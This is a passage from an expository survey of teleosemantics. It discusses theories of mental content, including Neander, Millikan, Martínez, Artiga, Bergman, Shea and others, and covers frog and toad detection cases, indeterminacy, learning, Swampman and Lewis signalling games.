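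Neander can reply that the theory depends on causes, not amounts of information. A worm's shape helps cause the pattern of light at the eye, whereas its food value does not. This distinguishes shape from food, but only if the facts about causation are definite enough. Martinez doubts that they are, because whether a causal claim is acceptable can depend on context. In some contexts it seems fine to say that a toad responds to bugs by responding to how they look, and Lettvin and colleagues wrote of a system for detecting "an accessible bug".

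### Red insects and smells

Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* describes a different difficulty, raised by the philosopher Peter Schulte. In the example, an insect turns red whenever it eats potassium. Toads snap at these insects only when the insects are red, and this habit evolved because toads need potassium. The insect's potassium causes its red colour, so the toad's visual system responds to potassium by responding to redness. The distality condition therefore implies that the toad's visual state represents potassium, but Neander wanted visual states to represent surface features, not hidden ones.

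Schulte thinks smell may provide real cases. Suppose an animal detects ripe fruit by the molecules the fruit gives off, and this response evolved as a means of detecting ripeness. Neander's theory then seems to imply that the animal's sensory state represents the ripeness of the fruit and not just an odour. Neander could accept this conclusion, which is not absurd, but then her theory would not guarantee that sensory states represent only surface features. That would depend on whether the hidden property happens to cause the visible or smellable one.

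Schulte instead appeals to constancy mechanisms, which allow a perceptual system to track a stable property while its sensory input changes. As a tennis ball approaches, its retinal image grows, but the ball still looks about the same size. A state that tracks the ball's size can't represent one particular retinal image, because many different images produce it. Schulte also requires content to be natural, so the content can't be a long list of alternative images either. When two natural causes remain, the content is the more immediate one, which in the imaginary case is redness and not potassium.

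Garson objects that constancy is only one way many different inputs can lead to the same state. Dretske's argument already covered all of these ways, including a state that either the sight or the sound of a rattlesnake can produce. Schulte could answer that his theory is only about perception within a single sense. Garson also considers the naturalness requirement ad hoc. Potassium and redness are both properties of the insect, so the choice between them isn't a problem about distance. Garson would keep Neander's response functions and use Dretske's argument about different inputs to explain distal content.

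This combination is more general than Schulte's theory, but it doesn't determine whether the toad represents redness or potassium. It also gives no determinate distal content to an animal with only one way of detecting something. Neander's distality condition can provide that content, which is a reason to keep it.

### Motion and distance

Other critics object to the requirement that the represented property help cause the state. Green (2017), in *Psychosemantics and the Rich/Thin Debate*, argues that this requirement gives the wrong content for seen motion. When an object moves from one place to another, people seem to see it moving. But on Neander's theory, according to Green, their visual state represents only that something is in the first place and then that something is in the second. The objection also matters for the toad, since Neander includes motion in the content of its T5(2)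 cells.

The difference matters when two lamps flash in turn, because they can look like a single moving light. This is normally considered an illusion, but the visual state would be accurate if it represented only something here and then something there. Neander might reply that the visual system responds to motion by responding to these successive positions. But the distality condition is about links in a causal chain, and an object's moving doesn't cause it to be in successive places, because moving just is being in a series of places over time. So Neander would need an account of how a system can respond to a property non-causally.

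Todd Ganson objects that the visual system estimates distance partly from cues that correlate with distance but aren't causally related to it. Suppose that, where an animal lives, objects with rounded outlines tend to be nearer than their surroundings. A rounded outline would then be a useful sign that something is near, even though being near doesn't make an outline round. On Neander's theory, it is hard to see how a state based on this cue could represent distance.

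In *An Alternative to the Causal Theory of Perception*, Ganson (2020) agrees that perception can't rest on accidental correlations. But two things can be reliably correlated because they share a cause, even if neither causes the other. Ganson argues that perception often succeeds through such correlations.

Under Neander's causal requirement, the magnetosomes in Dretske's bacteria can't have the function of responding to oxygen-free mud, because the mud doesn't cause the magnetic field to slope downwards. If they represent anything, it would be the direction of the Earth's field, and a bar magnet would make them misrepresent it. A theory that accepted non-causal correlations could let them represent the mud.

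Some philosophers therefore propose that R represents C if R has the function of varying with C, whether or not C causes R. This would help explain how a state can represent distance, but it also makes "food" a possible content of the frog's signal again, because the signal varies with the presence of food. Ganson's requirement of a common cause might not exclude "food", since an insect's appearance and its food value both result from the kind of animal it is. Defenders of this approach can accept that one state has several contents and argue that each is useful for a different explanation, but they would then give up Neander's aim of a single content for the state.

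### Thoughts about tomorrow

Neander intends the theory only for sensory and perceptual states, including unconscious ones such as signals about the orientation of edges. It could not cover all thoughts, because people can think about tomorrow, which cannot cause their thoughts. Beliefs and desires therefore need a different account, though this is not an objection to a theory of perception. A consumer-based theory might provide that account, while Neander's covers perception. It would then be hard to say where one theory stops and the other begins, especially in a toad, where the state that a sensory system produces may lead directly to a strike.

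## Why selection can leave content undecided

Millikan and Neander accept the same experiments on frogs and largely agree on how frogs evolved, yet they assign different contents to the frog's signal. One explanation is that past selection does not determine what the signal represents. Two arguments support this, one about properties that always occur together and the other about traits that selection favours for a series of effects. Both are separate from the problem of distal content, because being a fly and being small and dark are properties of the same object.

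### Properties that always occur together

In 1990 Jerry Fodor asked what would follow if, in the frog's habitat, every fly were a small, dark, moving thing and every small, dark, moving thing were a fly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is unrealistic, but Fodor assumed it for the sake of argument. A frog that snapped at all the flies would also snap at all the small, dark, moving things, and would benefit equally whichever way we described its targets. So we could say that its detector has the function of detecting flies or of detecting small, dark, moving things. If the detector's content depends on which description we choose, it depends on us, which teleosemantics was meant to avoid.

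The distinction between selection for and selection of separated the warmth of polar bears' coats from their weight, but the frog is a harder case. The fly's size, colour and movement triggered the snap and its nutrients then fed the frog, so both kinds of property made a difference.

Fodor also suggested stranger contents, such as "fly or pellet". If ancestral frogs never met a pellet, everything they caught was a fly, and so was also "a fly or a pellet". Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, replies that we could make the same argument with flying pigs. The argument works against any attempt to generalise from past cases, so it is unfair to expect a theory of content to answer it. This reply seems right, but it does not help us choose between "fly", "food" and "small, dark, moving thing", since each is part of a real explanation of how frogs survived.

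### A chain of useful effects

Neander's 1995 example is a population of antelopes in which selection favoured an altered form of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The new form increased their oxygen uptake, which let them move to higher ground, where the summer pasture was richer. Better food made them healthier, better at escaping predators and more attractive to mates, so they had more offspring. Selection favoured the haemoglobin for all of these effects, and each could be called its function.

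The frog's detector has a similar history. Its response to small, dark, moving things helped the frog catch them, which fed the frog and so helped it survive and breed. The content "small, dark, moving thing" comes from an early link in this causal chain, and "food" comes from a later one. Unlike Fodor's problem, the problem of choosing between them would remain even if many of the small, dark, moving things around the frog were inedible.

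Martínez, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, shows why the usefulness of the signal can't decide between these contents. Suppose we describe the signal as a detector of some property F. Its average contribution to fitness is then

FC = P(on, F)·w(on, F) + P(off, F)·w(off, F) + P(on, not F)·w(on, not F) + P(off, not F)·w(off, not F)

Here P is how often each combination occurs, and w is its average effect on fitness. The four terms cover hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections, in that order.

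Suppose a frog meets 100 small, dark, moving things, of which 80 are flies and 20 are bits of debris. It snaps at all of them, gaining 5 units of fitness from each fly and losing 1 on each bit of debris. If the signal means "fly", it has 80 hits and 20 false alarms, and its average contribution per snap is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 1 = 3.8. If it means "small, dark, moving thing", all 100 snaps are hits, and their average contribution is again 3.8. The figures must match because both descriptions cover the same snaps. Reading the signal as "small, dark, moving thing" rather than "fly" makes it true more often but lowers the average benefit of a true signal from 5 to 3.8.

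### Five answers about a pellet

Nicholas Agar proposed in 1993 that the content includes all the properties that helped cause the selection. Martínez and Artiga think the frog represents the kind of thing that has those properties. We can compare their answers with Millikan's and Neander's by asking whether a frog makes an error when it snaps at a small, dark, moving pellet.

| Philosopher | What the frog's signal represents | Is the frog in error? |
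|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Frog food | Yes |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | No |
| Agar | Small, dark, moving frog food | Yes |
| Martínez | A fly | Yes |
| Artiga | A fly, if flies are its only prey | Yes |

Neander thinks it would be strange to say the frog has made an error when its visual system is working as it evolved to. People often make mistakes without any malfunction, but Neander attributes these to learning and inference, and the frog's response is innate. This will not persuade Millikan, who holds that an item can fail because its surroundings are wrong, even when nothing is wrong inside it.

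The other four theories agree about the pellet but disagree about a small, dark piece of dangled meat, which is food but not a fly. Agar's and Millikan's theories imply that the frog's signal is true. Martínez's and Artiga's imply that it is false, which fits Lettvin and colleagues' description of the frog as fooled.

Agar's proposal avoids choosing between the properties, but Artiga objects that it includes too many. Being free of poison and being good for frogs also helped to cause the selection, so the content would become something like "small, dark, moving, nutritious, non-poisonous, fitness-enhancing fly". No biologist attributes contents like this. A theory needs to give plausible contents as well as determinate ones, since, as Neander pointed out, even a theory on which every mental state means "today is Tuesday" would avoid indeterminacy.

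### What keeps the properties together

Martínez argues that we should ask why the properties on the list occur together, rather than try to pick one of them. He imagines an animal with a brain mechanism that switches on whenever something orange and round is nearby, which makes the animal grab and eat it. Most of these things are peaches. Selection could favour the mechanism only because a property the animal could detect kept occurring with a property that was good for it. They kept occurring together because peaches reproduce, and their offspring are also orange, round and nutritious. Martínez concludes that the animal's state represents a peach, and that it misrepresents a cardboard orange as a peach.

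To turn this into a general method, Martínez uses the philosopher Richard Boyd's theory of natural kinds. On this theory, at least some kinds are clusters of properties that an underlying mechanism keeps together. The method has three steps:

1. Start with the properties that explain the selection, such as being orange and round and being nutritious.
2. Find the mechanism that keeps these properties together.
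3. Add the other properties that this mechanism keeps together with them, such as having peach DNA.

Different starting properties should usually lead to the same kind. If several mechanisms qualify, Martínez chooses the one that keeps the smallest set of properties together. Without this rule, the content might include the Earth's iron core if the whole planet were a single self-regulating system. He identifies content with the kind because attributing a content should give a compressed explanation of why the representation exists. "Peach" does this well because it explains why detecting orange, round things was useful.

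Artiga objects that the method might include the pattern of light at the animal's eye, which regularly accompanies the other properties. It may also fail for states that represent redness, which is probably not such a cluster. Artiga therefore starts from Millikan's theory, which limits the candidates to conditions that explain the consumer's success. The content is then whichever candidate best explains why the others occur together. Being a fly explains why something is small, winged and nutritious, but being small doesn't explain why it is nutritious. Similarly, honeybees that collect water to cool their nests represent water, because being H₂O explains why it is liquid and evaporates. If redness is the only candidate, it is the content.

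This gives a principled reason to prefer "fly" to "food", but only if the animal eats one kind of insect. Dragonflies eat mosquitoes, aphids, leafhoppers and others, and none of these kinds explains why the others are present. Artiga accepts that a dragonfly's signal would then represent "a mosquito or an aphid or a leafhopper", and so on, and considers "bug" a good approximation. The signal of a frog with a varied diet would represent a similar list of alternatives.

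That seems a serious weakness, because a species is on the list because it fed the frog's ancestors, and "food" already captures this. If a new species of edible insect arrived at the pond, frogs would, strictly speaking, misrepresent it every time they caught one, even if they thrived on it.

### Accepting several contents

Another option is to accept that the frog's signal has no single content. Daniel Dennett has defended this kind of view, as did Papineau before he changed his mind. Bergman (2021) argues for it in more detail in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*

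Bergman first argues that this indeterminacy is harmless. The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a much worse kind when he argued that a speaker's past use of a word is compatible with any future use. The frog's signal, by contrast, has a limited range of possible contents, all drawn from the explanation of its ancestors' success, and a distant helicopter is not among them. Bergman imagines a talking frog hearing a sentence that is indeterminate between "there is a fly over there" and "there is a small, dark, moving thing over there". The frog could still use the sentence to decide what to do.

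Bergman also argues that indeterminacy explains why philosophers still disagree about the frog, even about which answer a correct theory should give. If content is meant to make sense of behaviour, "fly" or "food" seems right, but if it is meant to reflect what the animal can tell apart, "small, dark, moving thing" seems better. Bergman concludes that both sides have identified real properties of the signal and are disputing which one to call its content.

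Bergman's diagnosis fits this case well because nobody disputes what triggers the frog's signal or what feeds the frog. Disagreement alone is weak evidence, since philosophers may just be defending their own theories.

In *Living with semantic indeterminacy* (2024), Bergman says that the view makes correctness a matter of degree, and that a signal can be correct in some respects but not in others. When a pellet triggers the frog's signal, the signal is correct in that something small and dark is moving past, but incorrect in that no insect is there. Bergman also gives up an earlier comparison with vague words such as "tall", because the acceptable ways of making "tall" precise have no sharp limit, whereas each of the frog's possible contents definitely meets the theory's conditions.

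### Whether the problem spreads to human beliefs

A belief that there is a fly in the room seems to be about a fly, and not equally about a small, dark, moving thing. Most philosophers would reject teleosemantics if accepting indeterminate content in frogs meant accepting it in beliefs like this one. Bergman argues that the first doesn't require the second, because beliefs have many possible causes and uses.

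Someone might come to believe there is a fly in the room by seeing it, hearing it buzz or being told about it, so the belief has no single trigger that it could represent instead of the fly. It might still represent a list of triggers, but learning can change the list. Bergman imagines a frog that learns not to signal after the pop of a pellet gun. If its signal meant "small, dark, moving thing", the frog would now fail to signal when the signal would have been true. Learning would have made it worse at representing its surroundings but better at finding food. It seems more natural to say the signal meant "fly" all along and the frog has become better at recognising flies.

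The uses of a belief rule out other contents. Someone who believes that there is a fly in the room might swat it, open a window or mention it to a friend. Each of these actions can succeed in the Normal way only if there is a fly, but none requires the fly to be edible, so "edible fly" is not the content.

This argument has gaps. Bergman concedes that the learning frog's signal might have changed its content as its triggers changed, in which case it didn't mean "fly" all along. The uses of a belief also share more than one condition, because any use that needs a fly to be present also needs an insect to be present. We could require the content to be the most specific condition they all share, but this would add a principle to the theory, and Bergman argues that a basic version of teleosemantics is enough.

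A third difficulty comes from beliefs that nobody could successfully act on. Martínez's example, which Bergman discusses in the later paper, is the belief that there was food in the Pinatubo volcano during an eruption. Past successes don't seem to determine what this belief represents, because several mapping rules could give the same result in every useful case but different results for the volcano. Millikan argued, about distant stars, that a rule established in ordinary cases also applies to remote ones, but this works only if the ordinary cases pick out a single rule. Bergman is optimistic that teleosemantics can solve the problem but leaves the solution to later work.

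So Bergman has good reason to think that beliefs are less indeterminate than the frog's signal, but has not shown that each belief has exactly one content. The argument also doesn't cover every human mental state. Artiga worries that many of the unconscious states that cognitive scientists study would be indeterminate, and some of these may have as few uses as the frog's signal.

### How accurate is the frog?

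How often an animal is wrong depends on which content we assign to its signal. The frog that snapped at 80 flies and 20 bits of debris was right 80 per cent of the time if its signal represents flies, and every time if it represents small, dark, moving things. The choice of content also affects what counts as a miss. A frog that doesn't respond to the motionless flies around it has missed something if its signal represents flies, but not if it represents small, dark, moving things.

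Biologists can measure how often an animal's behaviour succeeds without deciding what its neurons represent. Artiga reports, for example, that dragonflies catch their prey in about 95 per cent of attempts. But to measure how often the neurons' signals are true, biologists have to decide what those signals represent. Two biologists could watch the same film of a frog and agree about every snap, yet one could report that its signals were accurate 80 per cent of the time and the other 100 per cent, because they assigned the signals different contents. On Bergman's view, both could be right, as long as each specified the content they had assigned.

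## Learning, reinforcement and the need for a history

Natural selection shaped the frog's signal over many generations, so its content depends on what ancestral frogs encountered. But people can think about microwave ovens, traffic lights and television celebrities, which their distant ancestors never encountered. If functions came only from the natural selection of genes, it would be hard to explain how any state could represent these things. Philosophers call this the problem of novel contents, and most teleosemantic answers appeal to learning.

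### Recruitment by conditioning

A rat is in a cage with a lever that delivers food only while a tone is sounding. The tone produces a state in the rat's brain that at first has no particular effect on what the rat does. Sometimes the rat happens to press the lever during the tone, and food arrives. Each time, the food strengthens the connection between this brain state and the movement that came just before, until the rat presses the lever whenever it hears the tone. Psychologists call this operant or instrumental conditioning.

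In Dretske's terms, conditioning has recruited the rat's tone-state to control lever pressing because that state already indicated the tone. The state thereby acquired the function of indicating the tone. If a whistling pipe later triggers it, the rat misrepresents its surroundings and presses the lever without reward. The state acquires its function through the rat's own learning, so the rat's ancestors need not have encountered levers.

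Dretske also emphasised learning because of its role in explaining behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even after he stopped requiring learning for all content, the 1988 version of his theory still required it for content that explains behaviour. The rat's tone-state causes pressing partly because it indicated the tone in this rat's own life. A frog's genes, by contrast, would have connected its eye to its tongue even if nothing had ever flown past it. But Millikan's point about hearts seems to apply here too. This frog has the connection partly because of what its ancestors' signals indicated, so the content of an innate signal can also help to explain behaviour.

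### Selection without copying

Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, argue that conditioning is a kind of selection. They imagine a rat in a new place where red things are edible and blue things are not. One neuron responds to red and another to blue, and both connect to a third neuron that starts feeding. Eating red things brings a reward, so the brain keeps the first neuron's synapse and eliminates the other. The surviving synapse has the function of causing feeding, because that is why the brain kept it. Its activity represents something edible on Millikan's theory and something red on Neander's, so learning does not settle their dispute.

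Some evidence suggests that brains work this way. Rats will work to stimulate their own dopamine neurons in part of the midbrain. According to a widely accepted hypothesis, these neurons fire when a reward is unexpected. The dopamine they release may then strengthen only the synapses involved in the rewarded behaviour, though Garson and Papineau note that this step is less clearly understood.

The usual definitions of selected functions require copying. Hearts have functions because earlier hearts helped to produce more hearts, but the rat's synapse has no offspring. It only lasts longer than its rival. Garson therefore proposes a generalized selected effects theory, on which a trait's function is whatever it did that helped it to out-reproduce or outlast its rivals in a population. Garson calls this outlasting differential retention. The main argument is that selected functions are attractive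 because they help to explain why a trait is there and allow for the possibility that it malfunctions. Retention does both without copying, so Garson considers the copying requirement arbitrary.

Justine Kingsbury objected that this makes functions too common. When the softer rocks on a beach wear away and the harder ones remain, nobody thinks that hardness has the function of resisting the sea, or that an eroded rock has malfunctioned. Garson replied that the members of a population must affect one another's chances of lasting, as competing synapses do, whereas one rock's erosion makes no difference to another's. Critics then changed the example to rocks that grind against each other, as they do when crashing down a mountainside or turning in a tumbling machine. Garson now accepts that Peter Schulte's version of this objection requires a substantive revision of the theory.

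Requiring copying would exclude the rocks, but it also has counterexamples. Clay crystals can probably undergo a form of natural selection, yet a crystal that fails to split in two has not malfunctioned. A more useful test may be whether the item belongs to a larger system that it helps. The synapse survived because feeding benefited the rat, but no larger system benefits from the hardness of a rock. Godfrey-Smith's 1994 definition of function already includes a condition like this.

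Learning by reward would meet that standard. Connections in the brain vary, and which ones it keeps depends on their results. Classical conditioning lacks this feedback. When a bell regularly comes before food, a dog's brain links the two because the neurons for bell and food are active together. The link would form whether or not it helped the dog. But the dog still seems to have learned that food follows the bell, so teleosemantics needs another way to give such new states functions.

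### Derived functions

New states can also get functions from old mechanisms, such as the one Millikan described for matching a chameleon's skin to its background. On a yellow leaf, the mechanism is therefore supposed to produce yellow skin, and the yellow skin is supposed to hide the chameleon, even if no chameleon has ever been that shade before. The skin has a derived function, which it gets from the mechanism that produced it. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, spells out the definition. An item has the derived function of bringing about an effect E if:

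1. The mechanism that produced the item has the function of producing it and the function of bringing about E.
2. The mechanism brings about E by first producing the item.
3. The mechanism produced the item in approximately the Normal way, that is, the way that explains its past successes.

Garson and Papineau accept that this accounts for the dog. Classical conditioning evolved because it lets animals register whatever regularities their surroundings contain, and the dog's new link derives its function from the function of conditioning. Roloff extends the idea to human concepts. If people have an evolved mechanism for forming concepts of things they have just come across, then someone who first hears of democracy forms a concept with the function of collecting and storing information about democracy. That would solve the problem of novel contents, if such a flexible mechanism exists.

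Derived functions also cover the rat, because operant conditioning evolved too. Garson finds it cumbersome to deny that synapses have functions and then grant them functions by a separate route. Roloff replies that the route isn't separate, because any theory that allows a mechanism to have the function of matching one thing to another, as Garson's does, already implies derived functions.

The two approaches agree in nearly all cases about which functions a learned state has, but Garson and Papineau think addiction is an exception. Drugs such as nicotine and cocaine cause dopamine release without biological reward, and so strengthen whatever connections led to taking them. On their view, these connections have the function of getting the drug, a function that can't derive from a conditioning system that evolved to favour biologically rewarding behaviour. Roloff replies that the third condition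 requires only approximately Normal production. A false belief is still a belief even though something went wrong in its production, and dopamine strengthens synapses after a cigarette much as it does after a meal.

This reply shows that a smoker's connections can have some derived function, but not that it is the one Garson and Papineau mean. If the habit gets its function from the evolved system, it is supposed to bring a biological reward, and it fails. If it gets its function from the reinforcement itself, it is supposed to bring nicotine, and it succeeds. A consumer-based theory would then count the state that prompts the smoker to light up as false in the first case and true in the second. Garson accepts that a trait can have conflicting functions, but it is less clear that a state could have both of these contents.

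### Shea's theory

Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory treats evolution and learning as examples of a more general process. On this theory, a system has representations if it produces an outcome, such as a movement or its result, that meets three conditions:

1. *Robustness:* the system produces the outcome in response to a range of inputs and in a range of external conditions.
2. *Stabilisation:* the system produces the outcome now because it did so in the past. Natural selection can bring this about, and so can learning from feedback or the outcome's contribution to the system's own survival. Deliberate design can take the place of this condition.
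3. *Exploitable relations:* the system produces the outcome by using internal states that correlate with conditions in the world, or whose relations to one another mirror relations in the world.

Shea calls an outcome that is both robust and stabilised a task function. A state's content is, roughly, the condition whose relation to the state explains how the outcome became stable. For the rat in the cage, the outcome is getting food. It is robust if the rat can reach the lever from any corner, and learning has stabilised it. The state that the tone causes in the rat correlates with the lever being switched on. This correlation explains how pressing the lever kept bringing food, so the state represents that the lever is on.

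A rat in a maze might rely on structural correspondence instead. Suppose it has an internal state for each place in the maze, and the connections between these states mirror the paths between those places. If the rat uses the connections to find a short route to food, and this explains why it keeps reaching the food, then the connections represent the layout of the maze.

The theory doesn't require a clear division between producer and consumer, which makes it easier to apply to brains with highly interconnected parts. Shea (2024) also explains in *Can a Theory of Content Rely on Selected Effect Functions?* why the three conditions belong together. Outcomes that selection or learning favours often come to be produced more robustly, and many organisms achieve this by using internal states that relate to the world. Because these features cluster in nature, we can often explain an animal's success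 or failure by what it represents.

Some critics think the theory makes representation too easy. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't satisfy the robustness condition, but a plant that also closes them when the light changes does, though only minimally. It would be odd if a second trigger could turn a simple reaction into one that involves representation. Shea can say that robustness comes in degrees and that the plant is a borderline case, but then the theory doesn't draw a sharp line between systems that represent and those that don't.

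### The finches

Christie, Brusse and colleagues, in *Are biological traits explained by their ‘selected effect’ functions?*, raise an objection that applies to any theory that includes natural selection among the sources of content. Defenders of selected functions say that a trait exists because it performs its function. Christie and colleagues argue that this is true only when selection is unusually simple, and that it is often false when a trait's usefulness depends on how common the trait is.

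One example is the Gouldian finch of northern Australia. Red-headed finches are aggressive and drive black-headed ones away from nesting holes, but they also lose time and energy competing with each other. Black-headed finches put more effort into raising their young. In the wild there are about three black-headed finches for every red-headed one.

The hawk–dove game, a standard model in biology, shows how such a mixture can be stable. Two birds compete for a nest site worth V, and a fight has a cost C that is greater than V. The average payoffs to each type of bird are:

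| | Against an aggressive bird | Against a passive bird |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive bird | (V − C)/2 | V |
| Passive bird | 0 | V/2 |

If p is the proportion of aggressive birds, the two types do equally well when

p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V = (1 − p)V/2

which gives p = V/C. So if a fight costs four times as much as the site is worth, a quarter of the birds will be aggressive. If there are more, fights become too common for aggression to pay, and if there are fewer, aggressive birds do better because most of their rivals give way.

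The selected function of the red-heads' aggression is to win nest sites, but this does not explain why only a quarter of the finches are aggressive or why the two types coexist. It may not explain why there are any red-heads either, because a more detailed model implies that their population would collapse without black-heads. Christie and colleagues also imagine a few black-heads invading a population of red-heads. The red-heads would do worse than the black-heads until the numbers settled, so on the standard definition their aggression would have no function, even though the final mixture would be the same. Christie and colleagues think such complications are especially likely where representations evolve.

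Shea replies that a theory of content doesn't need to explain how common a trait is. It only needs to identify the occasions on which the trait helped and the conditions that explain why. Aggression helped red-heads when they met a passive bird at a good nest site, whether their numbers were rising or falling. Suppose one state in a red-head's brain correlates with other finches, another correlates with nest sites, and the two together trigger an attack. On Shea's theory, the first represents a passive finch and the second a good nest site.

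In *Pressing Christie, Brusse, et al.’s Objection*, Dewey asks what justifies singling out selected effects from the other factors needed to explain how common a trait is. Shea has a reasonable answer for a theory of content. Content is meant to explain why behaviour succeeds or fails, and the trait's past contributions to survival and reproduction show what counts as success. Kingsbury also argues that Christie and colleagues mischaracterise what selected functions are supposed to do. But Shea's treatment of the finches brings back the problem of overly specific contents. If the state responds to any finch but represents a passive one, it will often be false, just as the frog's signal would be if it represented only healthy flies.

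### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a chance collision of particles that produces an exact physical duplicate of himself. The duplicate, now known as Swampman, talks and behaves so much like Davidson that even close friends can't tell the difference. But Swampman has no ancestors, has never learned anything, and nobody designed him. If functions require a history of selection, his heart has no function and his brain states have no content, so he has no beliefs about philosophy and doesn't even see the trees in front of him as trees. Many people find this conclusion very hard to believe.

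Neander suggests that our intuitions about Swampman come from a habit that normally serves us well. In nature, anything as intricate as an eye is the result of selection, so we automatically assume it has a function, and we assume the same of Swampman's eyes. Millikan and Neander compare content to water. In 1700 it was natural to think there could be water that wasn't H₂O, but this was never possible, because water is H₂O. They argue that we can likewise imagine Swampman with beliefs, even though no such being could have them.

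This reply is harder to accept if Swampman is conscious. If experience depends only on the body's present state, he could have a sensation of red. It would then seem to him that something is red, and this looks like a state with content. Dretske denied that experience depends only on the body's present state. Neander and Papineau hold that a being could be conscious without any states with content.

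The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a different reply from Papineau, which allows that Swampman might have beliefs. On this view, teleosemantics is a theory of what beliefs are in the actual world, so a merely possible being is no counterexample. Schulte objects that this conflicts with the aim of reducing content to something else. The objection seems right, because if having content just is having a certain kind of selected function, nothing could have the content without the function. The comparison with water therefore supports Millikan and Neander's reply better than Papineau's.

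How long Swampman would go without content depends on the theory. Millikan's derived functions wouldn't help him when he starts to learn, because his learning mechanisms have no evolved functions to pass on. Garson's theory would allow a neural connection to gain a function as soon as his brain kept it over a rival because of its results. Shea's theory, which also counts contributions to survival, could give him contents once his behaviour had helped to keep him alive. Garson's and Shea's theories could therefore shorten the time he lacks content, but they still imply that his first words to Davidson's friends express no thoughts.

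### Functions without a history

Other philosophers keep the link between content and function but deny that function requires selection. On Bence Nanay's theory, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. He applies this to the representations that guide action most directly. Such a state represents a condition if carrying information about it would contribute to the organism's fitness. Swampman's states would therefore have content from the start, because information about a tree in his path would help him avoid it.

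Nanay's theory faces a difficulty because many things would contribute to an animal's fitness. A rat might do better if its ears could detect a cat a mile away, but their inability to do so isn't a malfunction. The theory therefore needs to limit which possibilities count. Garson and Papineau think that theories without selection generally have trouble with malfunction. Shea objects to functions that depend on the future because there are many ways the future could go but only one actual past. This objection is weaker against Nanay if the relevant benefits are immediate ones in the animal's present surroundings.

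Piccinini instead defines functions as stable contributions to an organism's goals, which are survival, development, reproduction and helping others. These are goals only in the minimal sense that pursuing them takes work and a population will eventually die out if none of its members achieve them. A trait that can't make its usual contribution still has the function if others of its type can. A deaf ear, for example, has the function of hearing because other ears hear. A sensory state then represents a condition if whatever produces the state has the function of making it carry information about that condition, and if the state can guide behaviour with respect to it.

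Piccinini's theory gives a clearer account of malfunction, but it makes an individual's functions depend on other members of its type. If a disease deafened every animal of a species, their ears would keep the function of hearing only if earlier ears counted too. The theory allows the relevant population to extend into the past, so it still depends partly on history. Whether Swampman's states have content would depend on whether his eyes and ears belong to the same types as ours, even though they don't descend from the same ancestors.

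### Optimised by a process, or optimised in structure

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski proposes that the meaning of a thing is what it has been optimised to reflect, a definition that does not mention biology. His *Teleosemantics & Swampman* distinguishes two senses of "optimised". Something is historically optimised if an optimising process, such as natural selection or a person's deliberate effort, helped to produce it. It is structurally optimised if we can predict many of its features by supposing that it serves a purpose, as we can predict many of a chess grandmaster's moves by supposing that the player wants to win. Swampman's thoughts are structurally but not historically optimised.

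Structural optimisation gives Swampman thoughts about the world, but it also awkwardly implies that a random pattern can have meaning. Somewhere in the universe, randomly moving gas particles will briefly form the pattern "1+1=2". Random motion predicts the behaviour of gas in general far better than any purpose does, but Demski argues that the hypothesis of a purpose would do very well for that patch of gas at that moment, so the pattern would mean something. Requiring historical optimisation avoids this result but denies content to Swampman's first thoughts. His later thoughts could still have content, because his brain would start to optimise them as he looked around. Demski regards the choice between structural and historical optimisation as largely optional.

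James Diacoumis, whose comments prompted Demski's discussion, suggests a way to distinguish Swampman from the patch of gas without appealing to history. Swampman has systems that produce internal states and systems that use them, related to each other just as ours are, while the patch of gas has neither kind of system. This seems a better reason to treat the two cases differently than how unlikely each one is.

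But Diacoumis concedes that without a history, it may be unclear which consumer a state is for. Suppose the trained rat's tone-state makes it both press the lever and prick up its ears. We can tell from the rat's training that its brain kept the connection to pressing because pressing brought food. A chance duplicate of the rat would have the same connections but no training to show which of them mattered.

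## How signals gain meaning in sender-receiver games

The trained rat's tone-state already indicated the tone before the rat had any use for it. Signals between animals may start without such a connection. Nothing about the sound of the vervets' eagle call seems to link it to eagles, and another sound might have worked just as well. The origin of such a call is also puzzling, because selection seems unable to favour either calling or responding until the other habit exists. Calling is useful only if other monkeys respond suitably, and responding is useful only if monkeys call when an eagle is near.

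In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis described a simple game for studying how signals could acquire meaning by convention. Philosophers and mathematicians have since used it to show how a sender's habit of signalling and a receiver's habit of responding can develop together.

### Lewis's game

The simplest version has two players, a sender and a receiver. Each round has four steps:

1. Chance puts the world in state 1 or state 2, with equal probability.
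2. The sender observes the state and sends signal A or signal B.
3. The receiver observes the signal but not the state, and performs act 1 or act 2.
4. Both players receive a payoff of 1 if the act fits the state (act 1 in state 1, or act 2 in state 2). Otherwise both receive 0.

Neither signal means anything at the start. Each player has four possible strategies, which give these average payoffs:

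| | A → act 1, B → act 2 | A → act 2, B → act 1 | Always act 1 | Always act 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **State 1 → A, state 2 → B** | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| **State 1 → B, state 2 → A** | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| **Always A** | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| **Always B** | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Two combinations of strategies succeed every time, and Lewis called them signalling systems. One uses signal A for state 1 and B for state 2, and the other does the reverse. Both work equally well, so only convention determines which signal means what. In a pooling outcome, the sender ignores the state and the receiver ignores the signal. The signals carry no information, and the players succeed half the time by luck.

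Signalling systems and pooling outcomes are both equilibria, because neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. But only signalling systems are strict equilibria, in which a player who changes strategy alone does worse.

Lewis assumed that the players choose rationally and know this about each other, so they already have thoughts with content. In *Signals*, Skyrms (2008) replaced rational choice with evolution or simple learning, neither of which requires the players to understand anything.

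### Meaning without understanding

The replicator dynamic is a standard model of evolution in a large population. If *x* is the share of the population using a strategy, *W* is that strategy's average payoff and *W̄* is the average payoff of the whole population, then

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(*W* − *W̄*)

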